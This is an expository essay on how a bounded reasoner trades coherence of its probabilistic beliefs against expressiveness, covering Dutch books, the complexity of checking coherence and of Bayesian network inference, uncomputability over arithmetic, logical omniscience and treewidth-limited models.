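# Restricted and coherent, or expressive and inconsistent: how a bounded reasoner should hold its beliefs

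## What are coherent beliefs, and what is being traded for them?

A degree of belief is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how confident a reasoner is in a statement. A set of these numbers is *coherent* if they could all come from one probability distribution over the ways the world might be. Someone who assigns 0.7 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain tomorrow is incoherent, because the two numbers must add up to 1. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1920s and 1930s that rational degrees of belief must be coherent, and much of statistics, economics and artificial intelligence has since assumed this.

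Keeping beliefs coherent takes computation, and it may be hard to do for a few hundred logically linked beliefs. A *bounded reasoner* has limited time and memory, so it cannot work out everything its beliefs imply and cannot always notice when they conflict. Every person and every computer program is a bounded reasoner. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (2013) proposes a standard for such systems called bounded optimality, under which a system tries to get the greatest expected value from its computation, whatever method of inference it uses. By that standard, coherence is one good among several, and a reasoner might sensibly decline to use its computation to maintain it.

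Roughly, a bounded reasoner can keep its beliefs few or simple enough that they never contradict each other, or it can have beliefs about nearly everything and accept some contradictions. To see why it has to choose, we need to define more exactly what coherence requires.

### Worlds and joint distributions

The statements A, "it will rain tomorrow", and B, "the train will be late tomorrow", allow four possibilities: rain and a late train, rain and a punctual train, a late train without rain, and neither. Each is a *world*, meaning an assignment of true or false to every statement under consideration. A *joint distribution* gives each world a nonnegative probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. All other probabilities follow from them. For example, the probability of rain is the sum of the probabilities of the two worlds in which it rains.

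Now suppose a reasoner holds these three beliefs:

- P(A) = 0.6
- P(B) = 0.7
- P(A and B) = 0.2

These beliefs are incoherent because no joint distribution fits all of them, although none looks odd on its own. The world with both rain and a late train gets 0.2. Rain has a total probability of 0.6, so rain with a punctual train gets 0.4. A late train has a total of 0.7, so a late train without rain gets 0.5. The probabilities of these three worlds add up to 1.1, so the fourth would need a probability of −0.1.

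P(A and B) must be at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, which here is 0.3, and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), which here is 0.6, so any value in that range would have been coherent. De Finetti proved that once a reasoner has coherent probabilities for some statements, the values it may give to a further statement form a closed interval, which is sometimes a single point. He called this the Fundamental Theorem of Probability. *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates* (Mundici, 2021) gives a proof that needs little beyond school mathematics.

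Any two of the three beliefs in the example are compatible. A probability of 0.6 for rain is consistent with 0.7 for a late train, and each is consistent with 0.2 for both happening together. But all three probabilities cannot hold at once. Agreement within small groups of beliefs is called *local consistency*, and it does not guarantee that the whole set is coherent.

The number of worlds grows quickly with the number of statements. A set of n logically unrelated statements makes 2ⁿ worlds, which is four for two statements, just over a million for twenty, and a 91-digit number for three hundred. Logical links between statements reduce the number. Mundici illustrates this with the football World Cup. "Brazil wins", "Spain wins" and "France wins" would make eight worlds if they were unrelated, but two teams cannot both win, so only four are possible. A reasoner benefits from this reduction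 only if it knows the links, and finding them can itself be hard.

### The Dutch book

The classic argument against incoherent beliefs is about gambling. Suppose a ticket pays 1 euro if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the standard set-up, in which a reasoner that gives the statement probability p regards p euros as a fair price to buy or sell the ticket at.

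Our reasoner will therefore buy a ticket on A for 0.60 and a ticket on B for 0.70, and sell a ticket on "A and B" for 0.20. It has paid 1.10 on balance. Here is what happens next:

| World | Ticket on A | Ticket on B | Owed on "A and B" | Total received | After the 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, late train | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Rain, punctual train | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.10 |
| No rain, late train | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.10 |
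| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.10 |

The reasoner loses at least 10 cents whatever the weather and the railway do. A set of bets like this, in which each bet is fair by the reasoner's own probabilities but the set loses money in every world, is called a *Dutch book*. The three bets together pay exactly what a single ticket on "A or B" would pay. So the reasoner has paid 1.10 for something that can never be worth more than 1, and it did not notice because the purchase was split across three bets.

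De Finetti proved in 1931 that this holds in general. For any finite list of statements with probabilities attached, either some set of bets priced at those probabilities loses money in every world, or the probabilities extend to a full joint distribution, but never both. A reasoner is therefore safe from Dutch books exactly when it is coherent.

One half of the proof is short. If a joint distribution fits the reasoner's prices, then every bet has an average gain of zero under that distribution, and so does any collection of bets, so no collection can lose in every world. For the other half, Mundici sets up a table with a row for each world and a column for each statement, and enters in each cell the ticket's price minus what it pays in that world. By Gordan's theorem, a result in linear algebra, one of two things must then be true. Either there are stakes, positive or negative, that make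 the total of every row negative, and those stakes are a Dutch book, or there are weights on the rows, none of them negative and not all zero, that make the weighted sum of every column zero. Scaled to sum to 1, those weights are a joint distribution that fits the prices.

A reasoner can refuse to bet, or may never meet anyone clever enough to exploit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the "sure loss" in the Dutch book theorem need not be a loss that anybody ever suffers, so the theorem doesn't settle how much incoherence harms a reasoner in practice. Ramsey and de Finetti both took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency. On that reading, the Dutch book matters chiefly as a symptom that the reasoner has put two different values on the same thing. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) gives an argument that doesn't involve money, borrowed from the philosopher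 Donald Davidson, who held that we can make sense of someone as having beliefs only if those beliefs are largely coherent. A system whose confidence in a claim bears no relation to its confidence in the claim's negation arguably has no belief about the matter.

### Coherent is not the same as right

Coherence concerns how beliefs relate to each other, not whether they fit the facts, so a coherent reasoner can be badly wrong. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster gives all the probability to one possible world, and every other belief follows from that, so a bookmaker can't find a contradiction to exploit. The forecasts are still worthless. An incoherent reasoner can also be nearer the truth than a coherent one. If a claim is true, someone who gives it 0.9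 and its negation 0.2 is incoherent, but is much nearer the truth than someone who coherently gives it 0.1 and its negation 0.9. Beliefs can therefore be more or less *accurate*, meaning near the truth, whether or not they are coherent.

*Calibration* is the property most often confused with coherence. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the statements it gives a probability of 0.7 turn out true, and likewise for every other value. Calibration compares beliefs with outcomes across many cases, so a calibrated forecaster's beliefs about a single case can still conflict. Suppose it rains on half the days in a town. Asked each morning whether it will rain, a forecaster always answers 0.5. Asked whether it will stay dry, it answers 1 on days that turn out dry and 0 on days that turn out wet. It is perfectly calibrated on both questions, but its two answers add up to 1.5 on dry days and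 0.5 on wet ones. Coherence requires them to add up to 1, so the forecaster is incoherent every day.

The gap also occurs outside the contrived example of that forecaster. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, observe that the usual evaluations of systems built to output probabilities measure accuracy and calibration. They add that neither measure would reveal a system that gives a 0.7 chance that a claim has support and, when asked separately, a 0.6 chance that the same claim lacks support. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that common interventions that lower a language model's calibration error leave its violations of the probability rules unchanged.

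Neither calibration nor coherence makes a forecaster informative. Matta and colleagues describe a predictor that attaches its overall success rate to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. Li and colleagues give a similar example for coherence, a system that must choose among three labels and always gives each a probability of 1/3. But we can check coherence without knowing the truth. For example, we could tell that the three beliefs about the rain and the train were inconsistent without waiting to see what happened the next day.

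### What a reasoner gives up

Coherence trades off against *expressiveness*, a word that covers two things. One is scope, meaning which statements the reasoner can have beliefs about at all. For example, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, and contrasts it with Markov logic networks, an earlier framework that specialises in one restricted domain at a time.

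The other is the range of distributions that a reasoner can represent over the statements it already has. Suppose a reasoner stores only the probability of each statement and works out everything else by treating the statements as independent. It is coherent by construction and compact, storing twenty numbers for twenty statements where an unrestricted joint distribution needs over a million. But if it puts rain at 0.6 and a late train at 0.7, it must put the probability of both at 0.42. If the train is late whenever it rains, the right figure is 0.6. The reasoner understands both statements, but it cannot represent this connection between them while keeping the late train at 0.7.

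Scope also makes coherence difficult, most plainly in mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues ask what probability one should give to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. For anyone who has not computed it, about 10% seems right. But if the digit is in fact a 7, the claim follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as any truth of arithmetic does. The laws of probability forbid giving a statement less probability than something that implies it, so a coherent reasoner must already be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without having done the calculation. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) make the general point in *Inductive Coherence* that a coherent distribution over the statements of arithmetic must give probability one to the correct output of every computation that ever finishes, which is a great deal to ask of a reasoner with limited time.

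A reasoner could demand certainty only about tautologies, the statements that are true because of how "and", "or" and "not" work. It could then still give the digit a probability of 10%. But as Mundici notes, checking a list of probabilities for coherence is still as hard as the satisfiability problem of logic, which has no known *tractable* method, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) states that no one should expect probability estimates made with bounded computation to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation too.

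A reasoner would like to hold beliefs about any question that comes up, in any pattern its evidence supports. It would also like a guarantee that those beliefs are coherent, and it would like to compute its answers with the resources it has. In general it cannot have all of this. That is true only if expressiveness includes both the range of questions the reasoner can answer and the range of belief patterns it can hold. For example, a dogmatist can pick one world, give probability 1 to every combination of the basic statements that is true in that world, and give 0 to the rest. The dogmatist can then answer any question built from those statements with "and", "or" and "not". Its beliefs are always coherent and take almost no computation, but they leave no room for doubt.

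On small problems, a reasoner's beliefs can be both coherent and expressive. With twenty true-or-false statements, it can list all of the million or so possible worlds, give each a probability, and use the list to compute the probability of any combination of the statements. With three hundred statements there are too many worlds to list, so the reasoner has to either restrict what it can express or accept some inconsistency.

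A *restricted design* gives up expressiveness. It limits the statements, or the distributions over them, so that every answer is sure to be coherent and practical to compute. The reasoner that treated rain and trains as independent used a crude version of this design. Better versions allow some connections between statements and forbid others.

An *expressive design* accepts a very wide range of statements and answers each as well as it can, but gives up the guarantee that the answers are consistent. Language models are the familiar case, since one can ask them for the probability of anything that fits in a sentence. Their contradictions can still be small. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) compared models' direct answers with the figures implied by their own answers to related questions. The two most coherent of seven models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, though others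 did much worse. Li and colleagues point out that when such a system's answers feed into decisions, the action taken can depend on whether someone phrased the question positively or negatively.

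## Why can a bounded reasoner not simply check its beliefs for coherence?

An expressive reasoner could try to find and remove its own contradictions. By de Finetti's theorem, its beliefs are coherent exactly when some joint distribution fits all of them, so it would need to check whether one exists. If every statement is built from a finite set of basic statements using "and", "or" and "not", an algorithm can always decide this, but it may not finish within the reasoner's lifetime. If the statements include those of arithmetic, no algorithm can decide it in every case.

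### One unknown for each world

Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, turned the search into a set of equations with one unknown for each world. Take the rain and the late train again. Let w₁ be the probability of rain with a late train, w₂ of rain with a punctual train, w₃ of a late train without rain, and w₄ of neither. The three beliefs from the earlier example, together with the rule that probabilities of worlds add up to 1, become four equations:

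- w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ = 1
- w₁ + w₂ = 0.6 (rain)
- w₁ + w₃ = 0.7 (late train)
- w₁ = 0.2 (both)

No unknown may be negative. Linear equations and inequalities like these form a *linear program*, which reliable software has been able to solve for decades. Here the equations have only one solution, in which w₄ is again an impossible −0.1, so no joint distribution fits.

Without the fourth equation there are many solutions, in which w₁ ranges between the familiar limits of 0.3 and 0.6. So the same equations that test a list of beliefs also give the range of probabilities a further belief can have. Nilsson called this probabilistic entailment.

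The check also has a geometric form. Each world corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the truth values of "rain", "late train" and "both", with one for true and zero for false. The four possible points are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The coherent lists of beliefs are the weighted averages of these points, and they fill a solid with the points as its corners. The list (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) lies outside this solid, so it is incoherent.

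The number of unknowns doubles with each unrelated statement. Twelve such statements need 4,096 unknowns, and Nilsson thought the method impractical with "a dozen or so sentences". A present-day computer can easily solve a program of that size, but because of the doubling, a machine a thousand times faster could handle at most about ten more statements.

The method works well for small groups of beliefs. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies it to language models. It collects a model's probabilities for a batch of events and uses the linear program to check them against everything the probability axioms imply. The model is given one role for each batch, such as weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that its answers in different roles should agree. A model can pass the test on every batch and still be incoherent across batches.

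Nilsson also suggested shrinking large problems by keeping only some of the worlds. The reasoner rounds each of its probabilities to 0 or 1 and keeps the resulting world if it is logically possible. It then adds worlds that differ from this one in one statement, then in two, and so on, until its resources run out. If the smaller program has a solution, the beliefs are coherent, because the missing worlds can have probability 0. If it has no solution, the reasoner has learned little, because adding the missing worlds might produce one.

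### Finding the right worlds

A reasoner can show that its beliefs are coherent using relatively few worlds, if it has the right ones. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) observed in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that if any joint distribution fits a list of m beliefs, then one fits that gives positive probability to at most m + 1 worlds. For three beliefs, this follows from the fact that any point in a solid with flat faces is a weighted average of at most four of its corners. For three hundred beliefs, 301 worlds are enough, out of at least 10^90 possible worlds.

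This makes coherence easy to demonstrate. Someone who has found the worlds can list them with their probabilities, and anyone else can add up the probabilities and confirm that they match the beliefs. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" answer has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that checking coherence is NP-complete.

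One way to prove this result uses the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any world makes every statement on a list true. Suppose a reasoner gives each statement on the list a probability of 1. These beliefs are coherent exactly when some world makes the whole list true, because a joint distribution that fits them must put all its weight on such worlds. A fast coherence checker could therefore be used to solve satisfiability quickly. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so checking coherence is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

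That argument uses only beliefs held with certainty. Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed that uncertainty can make coherence even harder to check. Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether every point in a network of points and lines can be coloured red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

This becomes a question about beliefs if a reasoner considers three statements for each point, "it is red", "it is green" and "it is blue", and gives each a probability of 1/3. The reasoner also gives probability 1 to the claim that a point does not have two colours, and to the claim that two joined points are not both red, not both green and not both blue. Each of these beliefs involves at most two basic statements.

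Suppose the beliefs are coherent. The three colours of a point exclude each other and their probabilities add up to 1, so every point has exactly one colour in any world with a positive probability. Joined points also have different colours in that world, so it gives a correct colouring. Conversely, suppose a correct colouring exists. Shifting every colour along by one (red to green, green to blue, blue to red) gives a second correct colouring, and shifting again gives a third. Giving each of the three a probability of 1/3 fits every belief on the list. The beliefs are therefore coherent exactly when the network has a three-colouring, and deciding whether it has one is NP-complete.

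In ordinary true-or-false logic, problems in which each constraint involves only two basic statements can be solved quickly. They can no longer be solved quickly once probabilities are added, and conditional probabilities can make them harder still. According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019), the check becomes complete for PSPACE, a class that contains NP and probably much more, if a single constraint may combine probabilities that depend on different conditions.

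Incoherence is also hard to demonstrate. When no joint distribution fits the beliefs, there is a Dutch book, which can be written compactly as a stake for each belief. But confirming that the bets lose in every world requires finding the world in which they do best. This is another NP-hard problem, known as maximum satisfiability, so the reasoner may have the list of bets and still be unable to tell that they guarantee a loss.

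A bounded reasoner cannot, in general, ensure coherence by obeying a short list of rules such as "the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1". *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) proves that once a reasoner has beliefs about combinations of two or more basic statements, any list of linear rules of polynomial length will let some incoherent beliefs through, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution.

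Real solvers do better than this suggests. Most use linear programming with column generation, which Georgakopoulos and colleagues also proposed. The solver starts with a few worlds, finds the missing world that would most improve the fit, adds it, and repeats until the beliefs fit or no other world helps. Each search for a world is a maximum satisfiability problem, so the method isn't guaranteed to be fast, but it doesn't require listing every world.

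Some patterns of beliefs are also guaranteed to be fast to check. If each belief involves at most two basic statements, and the links between statements form a tree with no loops, the check takes polynomial time. Trees are the simplest case of low *treewidth*, which measures how tangled the links are. Many restricted designs depend on keeping treewidth low.

### Starting from a coherent model

A reasoner might avoid the check by starting with one compactly described joint distribution, instead of a loose list of beliefs, and computing every answer from it. Its answers would be coherent because they all came from the same distribution.

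The best-known compact description is a *Bayesian network*. It arranges the statements in a graph without directed cycles and stores, for each statement, a table of its probabilities given the statements that point to it. For example, rain might have probability 0.6, and the train might be late with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.4 if it does not. The probability of a world is the product of the matching table entries, so rain with a late train gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and no rain with a late train gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The total probability of a late train is therefore 0.7. Any numbers between 0 and 1 in the tables give a joint distribution. Three hundred statements that each depend on at most three others need at most 2,400 numbers.

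To find the probability of one statement in a network, the reasoner has to add up the probabilities of all the worlds in which it is true, and there may again be far too many. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) reviews the main results, beginning with Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof that computing exact answers is NP-hard. The reason is again that a satisfiability problem can be turned into a question about a network. Each basic statement becomes a fair coin toss, each condition of the problem becomes a statement whose truth depends on the tosses, and a final statement is true when all the conditions hold. If the final statement has a probability above 0, the problem has a solution.

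If n fair coins set a formula's variables, the formula's exact probability is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so a reasoner that can compute it can count the solutions as well as tell whether any exist. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is trivial. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting remains intractable for formulas that never use "not". Setting every variable to true satisfies any such formula, but nobody knows a fast way to count the other assignments that do.

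Kwisthout (2007) notes that the yes-or-no version of the question (in effect, whether a probability exceeds some threshold) is complete for a complexity class called PP, which contains NP. So even when a model is known to be coherent, answering questions from it is at least as hard as checking a list of beliefs for coherence, and most computer scientists suspect that it is harder.

A bounded reasoner can often settle for a rough estimate of a plain probability. If it simulates the network ten thousand times and counts how often the train is late, the result will usually be within one percentage point of the true probability. But a reasoner mostly needs conditional probabilities, because it wants to know what follows from something it has observed. To estimate these by simulation, it has to discard every simulated world that conflicts with the observation, and if the observation was improbable,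 there may be none left.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a conditional probability is NP-hard, even if the permitted error is anything below 0.5, as the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* puts it. Answering 0.5 to every question guarantees an error of at most 0.5, so the theorem applies to any method that guarantees a smaller error.

The argument uses the same network of coins. Suppose the reasoner can estimate any conditional probability with an error below 0.5. It estimates the probability that the first coin is heads, given that all the conditions hold, and rounds the estimate to heads or tails. If the coin is heads in every solution, the true probability is 1, so the estimate is above 0.5 and rounds to heads. In the same way, rounding gives tails if the coin is tails in every solution. If it is heads in some solutions and tails in others, either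 choice still leads to a solution. The reasoner adds its choice to what is given and repeats the process for each remaining coin. It then tests the finished assignment against the conditions, which the assignment will satisfy if the problem has a solution.

An error limit in proportion to the true value, such as "within a factor of two", is no easier to meet. An estimate within a factor of two of zero must itself be zero, so it reveals whether the problem has any solution. Randomised methods can't meet this limit quickly either, unless they can also solve every problem in NP quickly. Roth found that even approximate counting is intractable for most of the restricted formulas in the 1993 paper. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* adds that several of the looser guarantees practitioners have adopted don't allow the problem to be solved efficiently either.

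### What the hardness results leave open

All these results rule out a fast general method only on the assumption that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems cannot be solved in polynomial time even though their solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Most researchers believe this assumption is true, but nobody had proved it as of December 2026.

They are also worst-case results, which imply that every method is slow on some networks, but not that a reasoner will often encounter those networks. Real problems tend to have structure that a method can exploit, for instance when many statements have no bearing on each other once the reasoner knows a few key facts.

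Dagum and Luby also found a large class of easier cases. In 1997 they gave a randomised method that approximates answers to within a chosen proportion of the true value. It runs in polynomial time if no probability in the network is too extreme, which limits how much one statement can depend on another. In the rain example, a late train is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as likely with rain as without, and a punctual train is 0.6/0.1 = 6 times as likely without rain as with it. The method is fast if the largest such ratio in the network grows no faster than a polynomial in the network's size. If rain always made the train late, the ratio for a punctual train would be infinite.

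Huggins concludes that the difficulty comes from determinism. The coin network was hard because the coins completely determined every other statement in it. This is encouraging for a reasoner that thinks about the weather and the railways, where few things are certain, but less so for one with beliefs about logically related claims, because a logical link is a dependence with no uncertainty in it.

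### Arithmetic

A reasoner that can talk about whole numbers has a worse problem, which doesn't depend on P versus NP. *Peano arithmetic* is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. A sentence is a theorem if the axioms prove it and refutable if they prove its negation. A coherent reasoner that accepts the axioms must give every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0. No computable assignment of probabilities does this, and the full proof is short.

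Suppose an algorithm could take any sentence of arithmetic and return its probability with an error of at most 1/4. It would return at least 3/4 for a theorem and at most 1/4 for a refutable sentence. We could then build a sorter that answers "yes" when the number is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. The sorter would always give an answer, and it would answer "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence. Its answers for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute wouldn't matter.

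We can now write a program D that uses the sorter. Given the text of any program q, D forms the sentence "q, when run on its own text, stops and outputs 0" and passes it to the sorter. D outputs 1 if the sorter returns "yes" and 0 if it returns "no".

Run D on its own text. It must stop, because the sorter always answers, and it must output 0 or 1.

- If it outputs 0, then "D, when run on its own text, stops and outputs 0" is true. Peano arithmetic proves this, since a record of the steps of the computation amounts to a proof. The sentence is therefore a theorem, so the sorter answers "yes" and D outputs 1.
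- If it outputs 1, Peano arithmetic proves that too, and so refutes the sentence. The sorter then answers "no" and D outputs 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the sorter cannot exist, and neither can the algorithm we built it from. Logicians call the theorems and the refutable sentences *computably inseparable*. The proof puts no limit on the algorithm's time or memory, so faster hardware would not help. Any error limit below 1/2, not just 1/4, would lead to the same contradiction.

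*Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that any computable beliefs about logic must leave something out, because the tree of logical implications grows too large for any program to hold in full. Coherent probability assignments do exist mathematically. Garrabrant and colleagues describe them in *Inductive Coherence* as weighted mixtures of all the consistent ways to settle every sentence that the axioms leave undecided. A program can approach one of these assignments by revising its probabilities forever, but it cannot in general know when a probability is within 1/4 of its final value. If it could, it could stop there and separate the provable sentences from the disprovable ones, which no program can do in general. Until the program proves a given theorem, its probability for that theorem may be arbitrary.

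The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a theory of inductive reasoning to have both a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a "learning machine" could use. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that these aims conflict, and that the conflict gets worse if we add the natural-sounding demand that the reasoner be certain of every *true* sentence of arithmetic, including truths that the axioms cannot prove. The reasoner's probabilities are then not only uncomputable but impossible to define by any formula of arithmetic. If such a formula existed, "this sentence has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved that no such definition exists.

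If a reasoner has to be certain only of what is provable, its probabilities can be defined again, but they are still not computable. One can also restrict the language. In their 1982 framework, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir required only that the probabilities of simple empirical sentences be definable. Mercier and colleagues, who examine that framework, object that this removes the reason for having arithmetic in the language at all. Another option is to keep only arithmetical sentences about numbers up to a stated limit, so that a computer can decide each one by checking every case. Mercier and colleagues consider that restriction draconian, and it does rule out any belief about a claim such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes".

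### Logical omniscience

Coherence requires too much even on questions that a computer could eventually answer. As with the digit of π, a coherent reasoner must be certain what a program will output before anyone has run it, even if the run would take longer than the age of the universe. *Logical omniscience* means already knowing every logical consequence of what one accepts. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised by 1950 that coherence requires it, as Garrabrant and colleagues note in *Logical Induction*.

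The Dutch book argument includes this requirement implicitly. Suppose someone multiplies two 300-digit prime numbers and publishes only the product. Any prime that long ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so a reasoner that cannot find the factors might sensibly assign probability 0.25 to the claim that the smaller one ends in 3. The person who chose the primes knows that it does, and buys a ticket on the claim from the reasoner for 25 cents. The ticket pays 1 euro in every world, because no logically possible world has different factors for that product. By de Finetti's definition, the reasoner has accepted a Dutch book, although its estimate was reasonable.

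Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the criticism that only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from every bookmaker. A bookmaker can exploit any other reasoner by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner lacks.

Many philosophers have responded by relaxing the rule that a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so that the rule applies only once the reasoner has proved the implication. The reasoner may then rationally give the claim about the prime factor a probability of 0.25, but until it finds a proof, the relaxed rule also allows 0.9 or 0.001. Garrabrant and colleagues think the open question is what a reasoner should believe about a logical link that it suspects but has not yet proved. Their answer, logical induction, weakens the ban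 on Dutch books so that it covers only bookmakers with limited computing time.

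## What does a representation that guarantees coherence give up?

A reasoner with a restricted design never has to check its beliefs for coherence, because it computes every probability from a single joint distribution, or a single set of them, simple enough to query. It can keep things simple by allowing fewer patterns of dependence between statements, covering only a short list of statements, or answering with intervals instead of exact numbers. Most research has gone into limiting dependence, where we can say fairly exactly what the reasoner loses with each restriction.

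### Dependence in the shape of a tree

In the small Bayesian network from the previous section, whether the train is late depends on the rain, and the overall probability that it is late is 0.7. If we add a commuter who misses a meeting with probability 0.5 when the train is late and 0.1 when it is on time, the probability of a missed meeting is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38.

Three statements make eight worlds, but the reasoner didn't need to list them. The rain affects the meeting only through the train, so once the reasoner has a probability for the train, it can leave the rain out of the rest of the calculation. A chain of three hundred such statements has more than 10^90 worlds but takes only 299 steps of four multiplications each, or about 1,200 multiplications. The same method works whenever the dependencies form a tree.

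It fails if the dependencies form a loop. Suppose rain also slows road traffic, and the commuter needs both the train and a taxi. The meeting now depends on the train and the traffic, which are related because rain affects both, so the reasoner has to handle them as a pair. It makes an eight-row table for rain, train and traffic together, and adds up the rows that differ only in the rain. This leaves four numbers, one for each combination of train and traffic, which is all it needs to work out its belief about the meeting.

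A *tree decomposition* extends this idea to any network. First, draw a line between every two statements that directly affect the same third statement, as the train and the traffic do here, and ignore the direction of all the arrows. Then sort the statements into overlapping groups called bags, and arrange the bags in a tree so that:

- every statement is in at least one bag;
- any two statements with a line between them share a bag;
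- the bags that contain any given statement form a connected part of the tree.

The width of the decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the *treewidth* of the network is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. In the commuter's network the bags are {rain, train, traffic} and {train, traffic, meeting}, so the treewidth is 2, compared with 1 for a tree.

The reasoner works through the bags from one end of the tree to the other, passing a small table from each bag to the next. A bag of w + 1 true-or-false statements needs a table of 2^(w+1) rows, so the reasoner processes at most roughly n × 2^(w+1) rows for n statements. With three hundred statements, that is 2,400 rows at treewidth 2, about 630 million at treewidth 20, and about 7 × 10^20 at treewidth 60, which is too many to process. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded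 Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, note that most software for Bayesian networks uses this method or a variant of it.

Treewidth can be large even if each statement has only a few neighbours. *Improved Bounds for the Excluded Grid Theorem* (Chuzhoy, 2016) gives the standard examples. A square grid with g points on each side has a treewidth of about g, so a model that links each pixel of a 100-by-100 image only to adjacent pixels has a treewidth of about 100. In an expander, a sparse network in which every part has many links to the rest, treewidth grows in proportion to the number of points.

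Most sparse random networks are this hard to compute with. Gao (2012), in *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference*, studied two-layer networks in which each symptom has a fixed number of possible causes, picked at random from a list of diseases. With three causes per symptom, Gao's formulas imply that the treewidth is almost surely a small constant if there is less than one symptom for every six diseases. Above about 0.63 symptoms per disease, it almost surely grows in proportion to the number of diseases. QMR-DT, a real medical database that Gao mentions, has about 600 diseases and 4,000 symptoms, or nearly seven symptoms per disease. Real diseases don't cause symptoms at random, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but exact inference in that database is generally intractable too.

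A statement with many direct causes is a particular problem because it has to share a bag with all of them. Suppose a meeting goes ahead or not depending on which of twenty people are ill. The bag then has 21 members, and the meeting's table needs 2^20 entries. If only the *number* of ill people matters, 21 entries are enough. In *Bayesian Inference in Treewidth-Bounded Graphical Models Without Indegree Constraints*, Rosenkrantz, Marathe and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for tables of this kind, which works on the original network without adding lines between causes. They also prove that with arbitrary compactly described tables, inference can be intractable even when the network is a tree. A guarantee based on treewidth therefore depends on the form of the tables as well as the shape of the network.

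Limiting a network's treewidth makes answering questions faster but can make learning the network slower. Computing treewidth is NP-hard, and so is learning the best network of limited treewidth from data. According to *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014), an exact method for the limited problem takes time proportional to about 3ⁿ for n statements, against 2ⁿ for the best method with no limit. For twenty statements, that is roughly 3.5 billion against one million.

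### The best tree and a lamp it cannot describe

Treewidth 1 is an exception, because a method that C. K. Chow and C. N. Liu published in 1968 finds the best tree quickly. The method uses *mutual information*, which measures how much we learn about one statement's truth value from another's. It is zero for independent statements and one bit for two fair coins that always match. For the rain and the late train it is about 0.21 bits.

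The method computes the mutual information of every pair of statements. It links the pair with the highest value, then the pair with the next highest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. With three hundred statements, it considers 44,850 pairs and keeps 299 links. Each link then gets a probability table that matches the data.

To see why this gives the best tree, measure a model's error as the average number of extra bits needed to record what happens, using a code designed for the model instead of for the true distribution. For a tree model with matching tables, the error is:

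(sum of the entropies of the single statements) − (entropy of all of them together) − (sum of the mutual information over the tree's links)

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record an outcome with the best possible code. The first two terms are the same for every tree, so the best tree is the one whose links have the highest total mutual information.

Two fair coins are tossed, and a lamp is wired to light when exactly one lands heads. The statements are X (the first coin lands heads), Y (the second does) and Z (the lamp lights). Only four worlds can occur, each with probability 1/4, but every pair of statements is independent. The lamp lights half the time whether the first coin lands heads or tails, and the same is true for the second coin.

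Every link therefore has zero mutual information, and all trees are equally good. Each one gives each of the eight conceivable worlds a probability of 1/8, so half its probability goes to worlds that never occur. The three statements have entropies that add up to 3 bits, but their joint entropy is 2 bits, so the model loses one bit. If the reasoner sees both coins and has to say whether the lamp is lit, it answers 1/2, although the coins determine the answer. More tosses won't help, because they would only confirm that every pair is independent.

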